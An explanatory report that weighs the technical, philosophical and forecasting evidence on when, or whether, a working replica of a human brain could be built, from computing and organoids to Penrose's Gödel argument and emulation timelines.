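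Computing power could still be an obstacle if a copy needs much more detail. The mouse cortex simulation gives some idea of how much would be needed. A human brain has about 5,800 times as many synapses as that model, and running at natural speed would require another 32-fold increase in computing power. Multiplying Fugaku's peak speed of 4 × 10^17 operations a second by both numbers gives about 7 × 10^22 operations a second. All 40 million H100s together could perform about 2.7 × 10^21, a twenty-seventh of that.

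This comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty, because simulations rarely come close to a machine's peak speed and better software could use more of it. The compact neuron models described earlier might also replace many of the compartments. Even if the 27-fold gap were real, hardware could close it in about six years at the rate of improvement from the Earth Simulator to El Capitan.

Simulating the brain's molecules is far beyond current computers. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain could take anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. At the top of that range, the world's AI chips would fall short by a factor of nearly 400 million. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds, or a few microseconds at most, while ion channels can take milliseconds or longer to open and close, so nobody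 could simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to learn much about its behaviour.

The estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term plasticity, which would require extra memory at every synapse. They also cover only running a finished model. Finding the model's parameters could require running it many times, and Zanichelli and colleagues say they cannot give a reliable general estimate of the computing resources needed.

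Sceptics can no longer cite limited computing power as a general reason why a replica must be decades away. It supports their case only if a copy must include molecular detail, which few people at the 2007 Oxford workshop expected. Schons likewise names data as the central difficulty. The four-premise argument at the start is stronger for not mentioning computing power.

### Chips that work like neurons

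Neuromorphic chips have circuits designed to act like networks of neurons. They usually store the data for each synapse close to the circuits that use it, which reduces the memory wall problem. They are also usually event-driven, meaning they do most of their work only when a neuron fires.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, introduced in 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, a machine with more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses.

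Announcements of such machines usually lead with the number of neurons, which makes the machines seem closer to a human brain than they are. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a person, but it would take nearly 1,200 to match 150 trillion synapses. Hala Point's neurons average only about 110 synapses each, compared with thousands per neuron in the human cortex.

The chips also suit simple neuron models better than detailed ones. A point neuron does little between spikes, so an event-driven chip can mostly avoid updating it during that time. The voltages in a detailed neuron change continuously, which makes such models hard to adapt. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the savings can shrink in large, densely connected networks with a lot of activity, because the machine has to track so many events at once.

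Neuromorphic hardware could make a finished replica faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't provide the missing data on the brain's wiring and parameters. A larger neuromorphic machine would need that data as much as an ordinary computer would. Some of these chips can change their own synapses, but they do so by rules that engineers choose, which may differ from the brain's.

### Brain tissue grown in a laboratory

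Brain organoids, small clumps of living tissue grown from human stem cells, avoid part of the data problem. Their cells already contain human ion channels and receptors, and their synapses change by the same rules as other human synapses, so researchers don't have to discover those rules first. The cells also arrange themselves into layers that resemble parts of an early fetal brain.

Most organoids are only a few millimetres across. They have no working blood supply, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from outside, and cells near the centre of a large organoid die. A human brain has roughly 36,000 times the volume of an organoid 4 millimetres wide. Researchers have transplanted organoids into the brains of young rats, whose blood vessels grew into the tissue and kept it alive. The human cells grew larger and more mature there than in a dish, but the rat's skull limits how large the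 tissue can grow.

Organising lab-grown brain tissue is harder than growing more of it. In an embryo, chemical signals tell each part of the brain what to become, and axons grow along definite routes to distant regions. Later, signals from the eyes, ears and body help shape the circuits. An organoid in a dish gets little of this, so a larger one would not necessarily be more like a brain.

Researchers have begun to add some of the missing structure by growing different regions separately and joining them. In April 2025, Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford University reported connecting four organoids to reconstruct the pathway that carries sensations such as pain from the body to the cortex. The combined tissue had about 4 million cells. When the researchers applied capsaicin, which makes chillies hot, to the sensory end, activity spread along the pathway.

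In July 2025, Annie Kathuria's team at Johns Hopkins University reported joining tissue from several brain regions and simple blood vessels into a single structure with 6 to 7 million neurons. The team compared it to the brain of a 40-day-old human fetus. An adult brain has over 12,000 times as many neurons, and its long-range connections take years to mature.

If someone grew a complete, working human brain, it could count as a generic replica, although it would be closer to a new brain than to a copy of an existing one. It would need a blood supply and a substitute for a body. It could not be an individual replica, because stem cells made from a person's skin carry that person's genes but none of their memories, just as identical twins share their genes but have different memories.

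Organoids could help sooner as a source of measurements. Unlike single neurons in a dish, neurons in joined organoids connect to neurons from other brain regions. Researchers can also stimulate them for months, which nobody could do to the same extent in a living person. Researchers would still have to check the results against mature tissue, because organoids resemble fetal brains and a rule that holds in them may not hold in an adult brain.

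## Whether a computer copy is possible at all

Missing data and slow microscopes are practical obstacles, which enough work might remove. But some people expect no software replica by 2060, or ever, because they think no computer could copy a brain.

Supporters of emulation such as Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the conjecture that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules, can compute anything that a physical system can compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such machines have limits. For example, no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Sandberg and Bostrom add that even if the conjecture is true, copying a brain might still take more computing than anyone could manage.

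### Working like a brain and being conscious

Whether a replica would work like a brain is a different question from whether it would be conscious. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) separates what it takes to simulate the brain's physical activity from what it takes to produce awareness. Someone can believe that computation is enough for one but not the other.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth comes close to that position. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism, at least roughly, but doubts that a simulated brain would be conscious. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get wet, and Seth thinks consciousness may be like rain in this respect. He said in an interview with Nautilus that he might be wrong.

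The sceptical claim about dates depends only on whether a computer can reproduce the brain's workings. If a machine built before 2060 matched a person's internal activity, remembered that person's childhood and kept learning as they would, the forecast of no replica by then would be wrong, even if the machine felt nothing. A proof that computers cannot be conscious would not delay such a machine.

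The two questions could be linked. If being conscious changes what neurons do, a copy without consciousness would behave differently from the original. But researchers could detect this fault in its workings without a theory of consciousness.

### Mathematics that no computer can do

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain does something that no computer can properly simulate. His argument resembles one that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961, which has met numerous objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

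Both arguments use a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Gödel showed that for any sound system F that covers ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements that F cannot prove. One of them, G(F), states in effect that F never contradicts itself. Anyone who knows that F is sound can see that G(F) is true, although F cannot prove it.

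Penrose (1996) gives the argument in roughly these steps, in a reply to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*:

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof that people could ever use.
2. Mathematicians trust their methods, so a mathematician who supposes this must conclude that F is sound. F′, which is F plus the statement "F contains all my methods", must then be sound too.
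3. It follows that G(F′) is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. The mathematician has now worked out something that F′ cannot, although F′ should contain everything this mathematician could work out.

Penrose argues that no formal system contains all human methods of proof. Mathematicians think with their brains, so he concludes that some process in the brain is beyond computation. He looks for it where quantum physics meets the physics of larger objects, and suggests that it happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. He admits that his reasons for expecting non-computable physics there are far from conclusive. A fundamental problem, he says, is to explain how the necessary quantum states could last inside microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next.

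Chalmers thinks the mistake is in step 2, because being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a computer. The contradiction arises when a reasoner who is certain that their own beliefs are consistent considers a sentence S that means "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, they would also notice that they believed it, which contradicts S. The reasoner therefore concludes that they do not believe S. That conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner now believes S after all.

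Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if mathematicians claim certainty only about statements that a particular computation never stops. S is not a statement of that type, but G(F′) is. This may avoid the paradox, but step 2 still requires mathematicians to be certain that their methods will never prove a false statement of that type. People can trust a method without being entitled to that much certainty, as Gottlob Frege did with his foundation for mathematics, which turned out to contradict itself.

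Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that he is describing what they could see in principle. But a replica only has to match a real person, including the errors. Penrose grants that it may not seem unreasonable for real mathematicians to be computational even if the ideal they aim at is not. He then asks how mathematicians who were merely computational could come so close to that ideal.

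In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of the AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a proof-checking program confirmed the proof, which is about 17 million lines of code long. Claude's part in the proof makes great mathematics poor evidence that the brain uses something beyond computation. It does not refute Penrose, because any proof that such a program accepts lies inside a formal system.

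### Whether brain function depends on living matter

Many philosophers have held that the same mental state could occur in very different physical systems, a view called multiple realizability. Pain is a common example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains. If this is true of the whole mind, silicon might do as well as cells. The philosopher Rosa Cao is doubtful. The case that Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes can be put in three premises:

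1. A working copy must reproduce everything that matters to how the brain functions, not only its electrical spikes.
2. Evolution has tangled the brain's signalling together with its metabolism, so many of its parts do several jobs at once.
3. Very few materials could do all these jobs in the same combination.

Cao therefore concludes that a silicon brain that works the same way as a biological one is much less likely than philosophers have assumed. This conclusion is about function and leaves consciousness aside, so it bears directly on the timing claim.

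The usual argument that a computer copy is possible is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaces, so the person carries on as before. Cao objects that a neuron has far more inputs and outputs than the thought experiment suggests. Nitric oxide, for example, is a gas that carries signals through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it almost everywhere. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal. Seth cites a study suggesting that neurons fire some spikes partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals.

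These examples are a serious problem for chips in a living brain, but less so for a brain that is entirely software, which could store the amount of nitric oxide at each point as a number. A grid of points one micrometre apart would have about 1.2 × 10^15 points in a human brain. At four bytes each, that is 4.8 petabytes, somewhat more than the 3 petabytes estimated earlier for all the synapses. With points 10 micrometres apart, it would be about 5 terabytes. Nobody knows what spacing would be fine enough, and the computer would also have to keep updating the numbers as the gas spread, but the task does not look impossible.

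An experiment that Seth describes supports this argument only in part. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. A copy of just the circuits' logic would have failed, but one that also modelled the layout and temperature could have succeeded.

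Similarly, a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism, as Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* points out in presenting Seth's view. That makes the model bigger, but doesn't by itself make it impossible. Cao replies that a simulation can be too big to run in practice, as the atom-by-atom simulations mentioned earlier are. How much this matters depends on the level of detail a copy needs. Seth notes that researchers have begun to develop measures of whether fine detail improves predictions about a system's large-scale behaviour, so experiments may eventually settle the question.

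Evidence from animals gives some support to multiple realizability. Weiskopf (2020), in *Functional kinds in the special sciences*, compares the early stages of vision in different species and argues that different physical mechanisms can produce the same function. However, all of those mechanisms are made of living cells, so they provide little evidence about silicon. Cao is open to machines reproducing narrow abilities but mainly doubts that they can reproduce the brain as a whole, which a full replica would have to do.

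Seth himself concludes that only living things can be conscious. Even if he is right, a replica could still work. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

### A brain without a body

Another argument is that a brain works only as part of a larger system. Seth describes the brain as constantly predicting and regulating the state of the body, and suggests that emotions depend on its best guesses about that state. If a brain needs signals from a body, and a body needs surroundings to act in, a copy of the brain alone would lack part of what makes a brain work.

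The premises are plausible. In the formula from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a brain's next state depends on both its present state and its input, so even a perfect copy would soon stop behaving like the original if it received no input or the wrong input.

But it follows only that a replica needs a body and an environment, which supporters of emulation already plan to provide. Their roadmap has chapters on simulating both, including sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. Linssen and Koene expect an emulated person to act through a simulated body or a robot, as the fly models already do with virtual bodies.

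It is less clear how realistic the body would have to be. People keep their memories and character after losing a limb or becoming paralysed from the neck down, so the brain can cope with large changes in its input. But a paralysed person's brain still gets hormones through the blood, and signals from the heart and gut through nerves that bypass the spinal cord. Builders could probably simplify the legs more safely than the hormones. Including a body adds to the work, but its signals to the brain should be much easier to imitate than the brain itself.

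Some objections about the body are about identity. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." That is a reason to doubt that a replica would be the same person, but not a reason to doubt that it could work.

### Noise and tiny differences

The brain's randomness leads to an argument that Sandberg and Bostrom raise against their own strict definition of simulation:

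1. Brain activity is noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly.
2. No copy can start in exactly the same state as the original.
3. The copy will therefore soon do something different.
4. A copy that does something different is not a replica.

The first three premises are probably true, and better measurements would help little. Suppose that small errors double every 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a billion would become as large as the signal itself after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 0.1 seconds. Even the rounding in standard 64-bit numbers, about one part in 4.5 × 10^15, would separate two runs of the same model in roughly half a second. The real doubling time is unknown, but at any plausible value nobody could predict one brain's exact future for long.

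Premise 4 is mistaken because a replica does not have to make that prediction. If a living brain could be returned to an earlier state and run again with different random noise, it would also do something different, so by premise 4's standard it would not count as a replica of itself. Under the looser test described earlier, a replica only has to match the brain's typical behaviour, including how likely each response is. Seth, who doubts much else about digital brains, accepts that computers can simulate random processes in this statistical sense, though not always exactly.

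Weather forecasting has the same two goals. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day five years from now, but a good climate model can estimate how often it rains there in July. Before scanning a person's brain, researchers could have them repeat the same tasks on many days and record their reaction times, word choices and how often they take risks. The replica should then show similar averages and a similar spread, even if no single response matches.

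Noise would not explain every error in a copy. If the copy's neurons were all slightly too excitable, its average activity would shift, and averaging over more runs would not correct the shift. The argument from noise therefore gives no reason to think a replica is impossible, but noise makes a replica harder to check, because builders need many observations to tell a systematic fault from chance.

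### Replicas made of other materials

A replica does not have to be software, so an argument that digital computers cannot copy the brain may not rule out other kinds of replica. The table shows what each argument would rule out if sound.

| Argument | Digital computer | Brain-like hardware | Brain grown from living cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain does something no computer can | Ruled out | Possible with the right physics | Possible |
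| Function depends on living matter | Ruled out | Very unlikely | Possible |
| A brain needs a body and a world | Needs both | Needs both | Needs both |
| Noise makes copies diverge | No exact match | No exact match | No exact match |

*The ascendancy of man* (Patel, 1995) reports Penrose's view that people could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device, perhaps a non-biological one, if they learned to use the physics that he thinks the brain relies on. Penrose's objection therefore applies only to artificial brains that work by computation.

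Chips that use physical processes like the brain's are an intermediate case. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with its target, from a duplicate, which also has the same relevant physical properties and causes. An artificial heart is a duplicate because it pumps blood. The paper argues that some analogue chips could duplicate neural structures. These chips contain memristors, components whose conductivity changes with the current that has passed through them, much as a synapse changes with use. But the paper makes this claim only for simple models of neurons, which Cao argues leave out too much.

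If Cao is right, the best remaining material is living tissue. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, but nobody has built a living system without carbon that could serve as a brain. A brain grown from human cells would start without anyone's memories. To make it a replica of one person's brain, its builders would have to make its neurons grow into that person's exact wiring, with synapses of the right strengths, and no known method comes close to doing that.

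## Past promises and present forecasts

Several people have predicted when an artificial human brain would be built, and some of those dates have passed without one. Sceptics point to these failures in response to newer forecasts, which range from the late 2040s to the 22nd century.

### Markram's ten years

On 22 July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain in a computer, Ed Yong recalls in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). "We can do it within 10 years," said Markram, who led Blue Brain, the Swiss project behind the rat cortex model described earlier. He said that if Blue Brain succeeded, ten years later he would show a TED audience a hologram of the simulated brain, according to Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*.

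Markram told the director of *In Silico*, a documentary about the Blue Brain project, that the simulated brain would be conscious and speak languages. About three years into filming, the director began to have doubts. According to Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, Blue Brain could show visitors a beautiful film of a square millimetre of simulated rat brain, but had made little progress towards simulating a human brain.

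Markram was much less patient with other people's claims. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, work that won a major computing prize. Markram wrote to IBM calling it a hoax and a scam, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. The field had no agreed test to settle the argument, and it still has none.

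### The Human Brain Project

On 23 January 2013 the European Commission gave Markram's next proposal, the Human Brain Project, one of two research grants of about a billion euros each. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that many neuroscientists were already angry about the idea and its cost.

The protest became public in July 2014, when more than 250 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project. Peter Dayan, who directed the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called its main apparent goal "radically premature" in an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2020). More than 800 neuroscientists eventually signed an open letter objecting to the plan to simulate a brain and to Markram's leadership. A review panel appointed by the Commission agreed with some of the criticism, and in 2015 Markram lost his position as leader. The project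 then put more of its effort into databases and software for other researchers.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. Research Professional News' *The successes and setbacks of the Human Brain Project* reports that it began with a budget of €1 billion and spent about €600 million. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* puts the total at €607 million, including partners' contributions, and lists more than 500 researchers, 155 institutions, over 3,000 publications and 92 patent applications. That total averages less than €4 million per institution over ten years.

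Nobody produced a simulated human brain of the kind Markram had described. In the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), a panel of independent experts praised the project's digital brain atlases, simulation software and work on brain-like chips. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the verdict strongly positive, though EBRAINS is the project's successor and has an interest in saying so. Mineault is less impressed, and quotes the reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration, who found its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them. The two verdicts are compatible because Mineault was judging a simulation rather than the broad research programme the panel assessed.

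By 2019 Markram was describing a more modest aim. He told Yong that he had never meant the simulation to do much of anything, and that it was a test bed where scientists could try out ideas without experimenting on animals. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay replied that this was circular, since researchers would need very advanced knowledge of the brain to build such a test bed.

Sebastian Seung of Princeton University asked the makers of *In Silico* how anybody would have known whether the activity in Blue Brain's simulation was right or wrong if it had looked different. Byrnes raises the same difficulty about copying without understanding, and more computing power would not have solved it. Mineault thinks the project's main scientific mistake was relying so heavily on computation. Many of the tools for measuring the details it wanted to simulate did not exist, and the collaboration never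 planned to take those measurements itself.

### What missed deadlines can show

Markram was not the only person to name a date.

| Who | Made in | Promise or expectation | Due by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Successful mind uploading | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Henry Markram | 2009 | Simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| David Dalrymple | 2011 | Solution to the worm problem | 2020 | Missed |
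| Human Brain Project | 2013 | Computer model of the human brain | 2023 | Atlases and software instead |

Kurzweil's date is more than a decade away, so he has not yet missed it, although critics sometimes count it among the failures. An intermediate step is easier to judge. His book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that in the 2020s, robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels would be scanning it from inside. Three years of the decade remain, and nobody has anything like these robots.

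These failures are a good reason to discount a date from someone who is raising money for a project. Markram needed funders, and a promise of ten years is more attractive than one of fifty. The failures are weaker evidence of how long the work would take with enough resources. Even if the Human Brain Project had spent its whole €607 million on copying a brain, that would have been well under a tenth of what Schons expects a human emulation to cost. The project also lacked the measurements and a way to check its results, so it was a poor test of whether the task is possible.

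A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little a run of failures proves by itself. Suppose someone knows only that people have tried to do something for n years without success, and at the outset considered every possible yearly chance of success equally likely. The probability that they will still not have succeeded after another m years is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Blue Brain began in 2005, so n is 21, and 2060 is 34 years away. The formula gives a 22/56, or 39%, chance of failure by 2060, which leaves a 61% chance of success. Counting from the first worm map in 1986 would lower the chance of success to 45%. Neither number is a sensible forecast, because the rule leaves out everything biologists know about brains. But the calculation does mean that sceptics cannot rely on a list of missed deadlines and need the evidence about wiring, parameters and learning.

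Some estimates may also have been too pessimistic. For example, Schons has since cut the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of the cost of a mouse wiring map by well over 90%.

Mineault found that some predictions in a 2014 book of essays about the future of neuroscience came true. In it, planners at the Allen Institute described how they would catalogue the mouse brain's cell types and connections, and they later delivered the datasets they had proposed. Mineault's explanation is that a detailed plan usually succeeds if it has a budget and an organisation behind it. The sample is small, and the planners were partly predicting their own work. Still, it is useful to check whether any new forecast has such a plan behind it, and so far nobody has a funded plan for emulating a human brain.

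### What 312 neuroscientists expect

The best evidence of what neuroscientists expect is a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, published in June 2025. They contacted two groups between August and October 2024. Of the 273 researchers they could reach by email who had published on the physical basis of memory, 33 (12.1%) responded. Of 3,830 contributors to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, 279 (7.3%) responded. Of these 312 participants, 230 finished the survey.

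The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. For worms, mice and humans separately, participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one individual's brain would have been emulated. The table shows the median answers.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
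|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

At least half the participants therefore put the chance of a human emulation by 2060 at no more than about 10%. This is the strongest support for the sceptical claim in any forecast. But only 10.3% of participants gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever existing.

The dates are less precise than they look. Participants chose from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095, then offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who had 2115 in mind had to pick 2125. Some participants also admitted how little they knew. One, commenting on where memories are stored, called the answer "wild speculation".

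Most of the survey was about memory. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synapse strengths. But only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a still picture of a whole brain, including its molecules. About a third (32.1%) disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

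The participants disagreed about how detailed the picture would have to be. Most thought it would have to record the types and positions of at least some individual molecules, and most thought it could leave out how atoms are arranged within them. If they are right, today's wiring maps lack information needed for a replica of an individual brain.

The survey's most quoted result is the median participant's estimate of a 40% chance that a preserved brain would be enough, in theory, to make an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The question was about a laboratory animal's brain, preserved perfectly by fixing the tissue chemically before cooling it for storage. It also assumed that researchers had plenty of recordings from other animals of the same species and knew the electrical behaviour of every cell type. With recordings from the preserved animal, taken while it was alive,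 the median rose to 62%.

This 40% estimate has no date attached, and it doesn't apply to a brain preserved under ordinary conditions after death. Respondents also disagreed more than the average suggests. On a similar question, whether at least some memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the others, with a median of 30% against 50%, though with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance.

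Two of the three authors have a professional interest in brain preservation. Andrew McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, and Emil Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. A grant from CryoDAO, which funds research on preservation by cooling, paid for the study. These interests might have encouraged optimistic questions about preserved brains, such as ones that assume perfect preservation. They are unlikely to explain the median date of 2125, because such a late date is bad for the preservation business.

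The low response rates are a bigger worry. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on emulation had no special reason to respond. Still, the people who responded may differ from the thousands who didn't. Knowing a lot about neurons also doesn't make someone good at predicting how quickly imaging will get cheaper. The survey also closed months before Google released PATHFINDER, the tracing software that changed Schons's estimate for the mouse.

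### A forecast from 100,000 scenarios

A different approach is to break the problem into parts and estimate a date for each. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this with a computer model that generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, the program drew these values at random:

- **Level of detail:** most often around the level of ion channels and the electrical behaviour of parts of neurons, which determines how much computing a brain needs.
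- **Computing budget:** between $1 million and $1 billion.
- **Start of serious research:** some time in the 30 years after 2014.
- **Time to develop scanning:** about 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 years.
- **Time to learn how to turn scans into models:** counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

A forecast of computer prices then gave the year in which the budget would buy enough computing. An emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements does:

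T(emulation) = max(T(computing), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

Among the futures in which an emulation ever arrived, a quarter had one by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% had one before 2040. In 20% of all futures, computers never became powerful enough. Interpolating between 2053 and 2064 gives about a 41% chance of emulation by 2060 if it ever arrives, or about 33% after allowing for the futures in which it never does.

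These dates depend heavily on the price of computing. An earlier version used a different set of historical prices and gave a median of 2059. Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that Sandberg had assumed prices would soon stop falling. Sandberg later tried a curve with no such floor, but it followed the slower long-run trend, which moved the median to 2115 even though the assumptions about the brain had not changed.

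In the main version of the model, Sandberg classes 56% of the scenarios as limited by computing, 35% by neuroscience and 8% by scanning. Today's AI chips have largely removed the computing limit, unless a copy needs molecular detail, so an updated model would probably give an earlier date. But Sandberg's budget covers only computing. The model assumes that somebody will start serious work on scanning by 2044 and can pay for it, which now looks more doubtful than the computing. Sandberg calls the result largely a combination of personal guesses and warns readers to treat it with great caution.

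Even identifying the obstacle is hard. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They named the development of tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain as one of the two biggest uncertainties. Such probes remain speculative, while methods for scanning preserved tissue have improved enormously.

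### A forecast with a budget

Schons gives the most optimistic recent date from someone who has studied the field closely. If researchers first emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

This forecast is very uncertain. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The human date could therefore be anywhere from the late 2040s, in the best case, to the late 2090s. Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because its builders would have to combine data from many people. A replica of one person's brain would come later, if at all.

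The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* broadly accepts these dates but adds that they depend on current levels of investment. Those levels are hard to reconcile with Schons's budget of "tens of billions" of dollars. The memo puts spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, it would take more than 300 years to spend $10 billion, the low end of that budget. Schons's date makes more sense as a forecast of what could happen if funders increased their spending many times over after early successes with small brains.

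### Why the dates differ

The forecasts are easier to compare once it is clear what each one predicts.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date | Range | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A copy that behaves just like one particular brain | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% to 90% confidence) | Not specified |
| Schons | A convincing generic human emulation | Late 2040s, if things go well | Up to 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, perhaps ten times more |
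| Sandberg, main version | A human emulation at natural speed | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) | $1 million to $1 billion, for computing only |
| Sandberg, slower computing | The same | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 (middle half) | The same |

Much of the almost 80-year gap between Schons's date and the survey's comes from comparing a best case with a median. With 50 years of delay, Schons's date moves to the late 2090s, well inside the survey's range. The survey was also about a harder goal, a replica that behaves just like a particular person, which a generic replica would not. Adding the years needed to get from a generic replica to an individual one would narrow the gap further.

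The survey participants and Schons do disagree about small animals, and that disagreement will be settled sooner. The median participant expected a worm emulation in 2045, while Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive by about 2034. Both forecasts could be right, because the worm's neural activity is hard to record, but an accurate fly emulation by 2034 would suggest that the participants had been too cautious.

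Advanced AI could change all of these dates. Schons doubts that it would speed up every step, because so much of the work is physical. The survey left participants to make their own assumptions about AI.

Funding may affect forecasts more than any of the technical guesses. A forecaster who expects a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project will give a much earlier date than one who expects the field to stay as it is, even if they agree about the biology. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that about $100 million could pay for an attempt at emulating an insect-sized brain or for a first wiring map of a mouse brain, and about $1 billion for an attempt at a mouse emulation. For a human brain, they imagine governments, charities and companies together spending more than $10 billion, starting in about a decade or later.

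Present funding is far below that. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world has spent roughly $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past 20 years, divided among many small academic grants. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even with people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software included. The Human Brain Project alone involved more than 500 researchers, though most of them were not trying to emulate a brain.

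The field's small size is a reason to expect slow progress, but it also makes forecasts less reliable, because one rich donor could double what the world spends on emulation. No single donor could do that in cancer research. The money might also go to a project that only sounds like emulation. In November 2026 Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain with money from private donors. Stanford has not said how much they are giving. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head, so they cannot show individual synapses. A model trained on them could simulate human brain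 activity very well without bringing emulation much closer.

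## Whether advanced AI would shorten the wait

Most forecasts of a human replica assume that people will go on doing most of the research. If AI soon does it instead, a date based on today's pace could be decades too late. This objection is hard to answer because it is consistent with everything sceptics say about how little anyone can measure now. The only disagreement is about how long that will last.

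### AI that does research

AI is already speeding up AI development. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treat this estimate as their most important evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

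In November 2026 they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, their member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A forecast that changes so quickly could change back, but their methods all gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

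These forecasts are about work done on a computer. AI mostly needs more computing power to improve AI software, but to study neurons it has to wait for cells to grow. How much advanced AI would shorten the wait for a replica therefore depends on how much of the work is physical.

### What AI could speed up

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a brain | Finding better chemical recipes | Weeks for chemicals to soak in and gels to set |
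| Imaging | Designing and running faster microscopes | Building thousands of them |
| Tracing neurons | Nearly everything | Very little |
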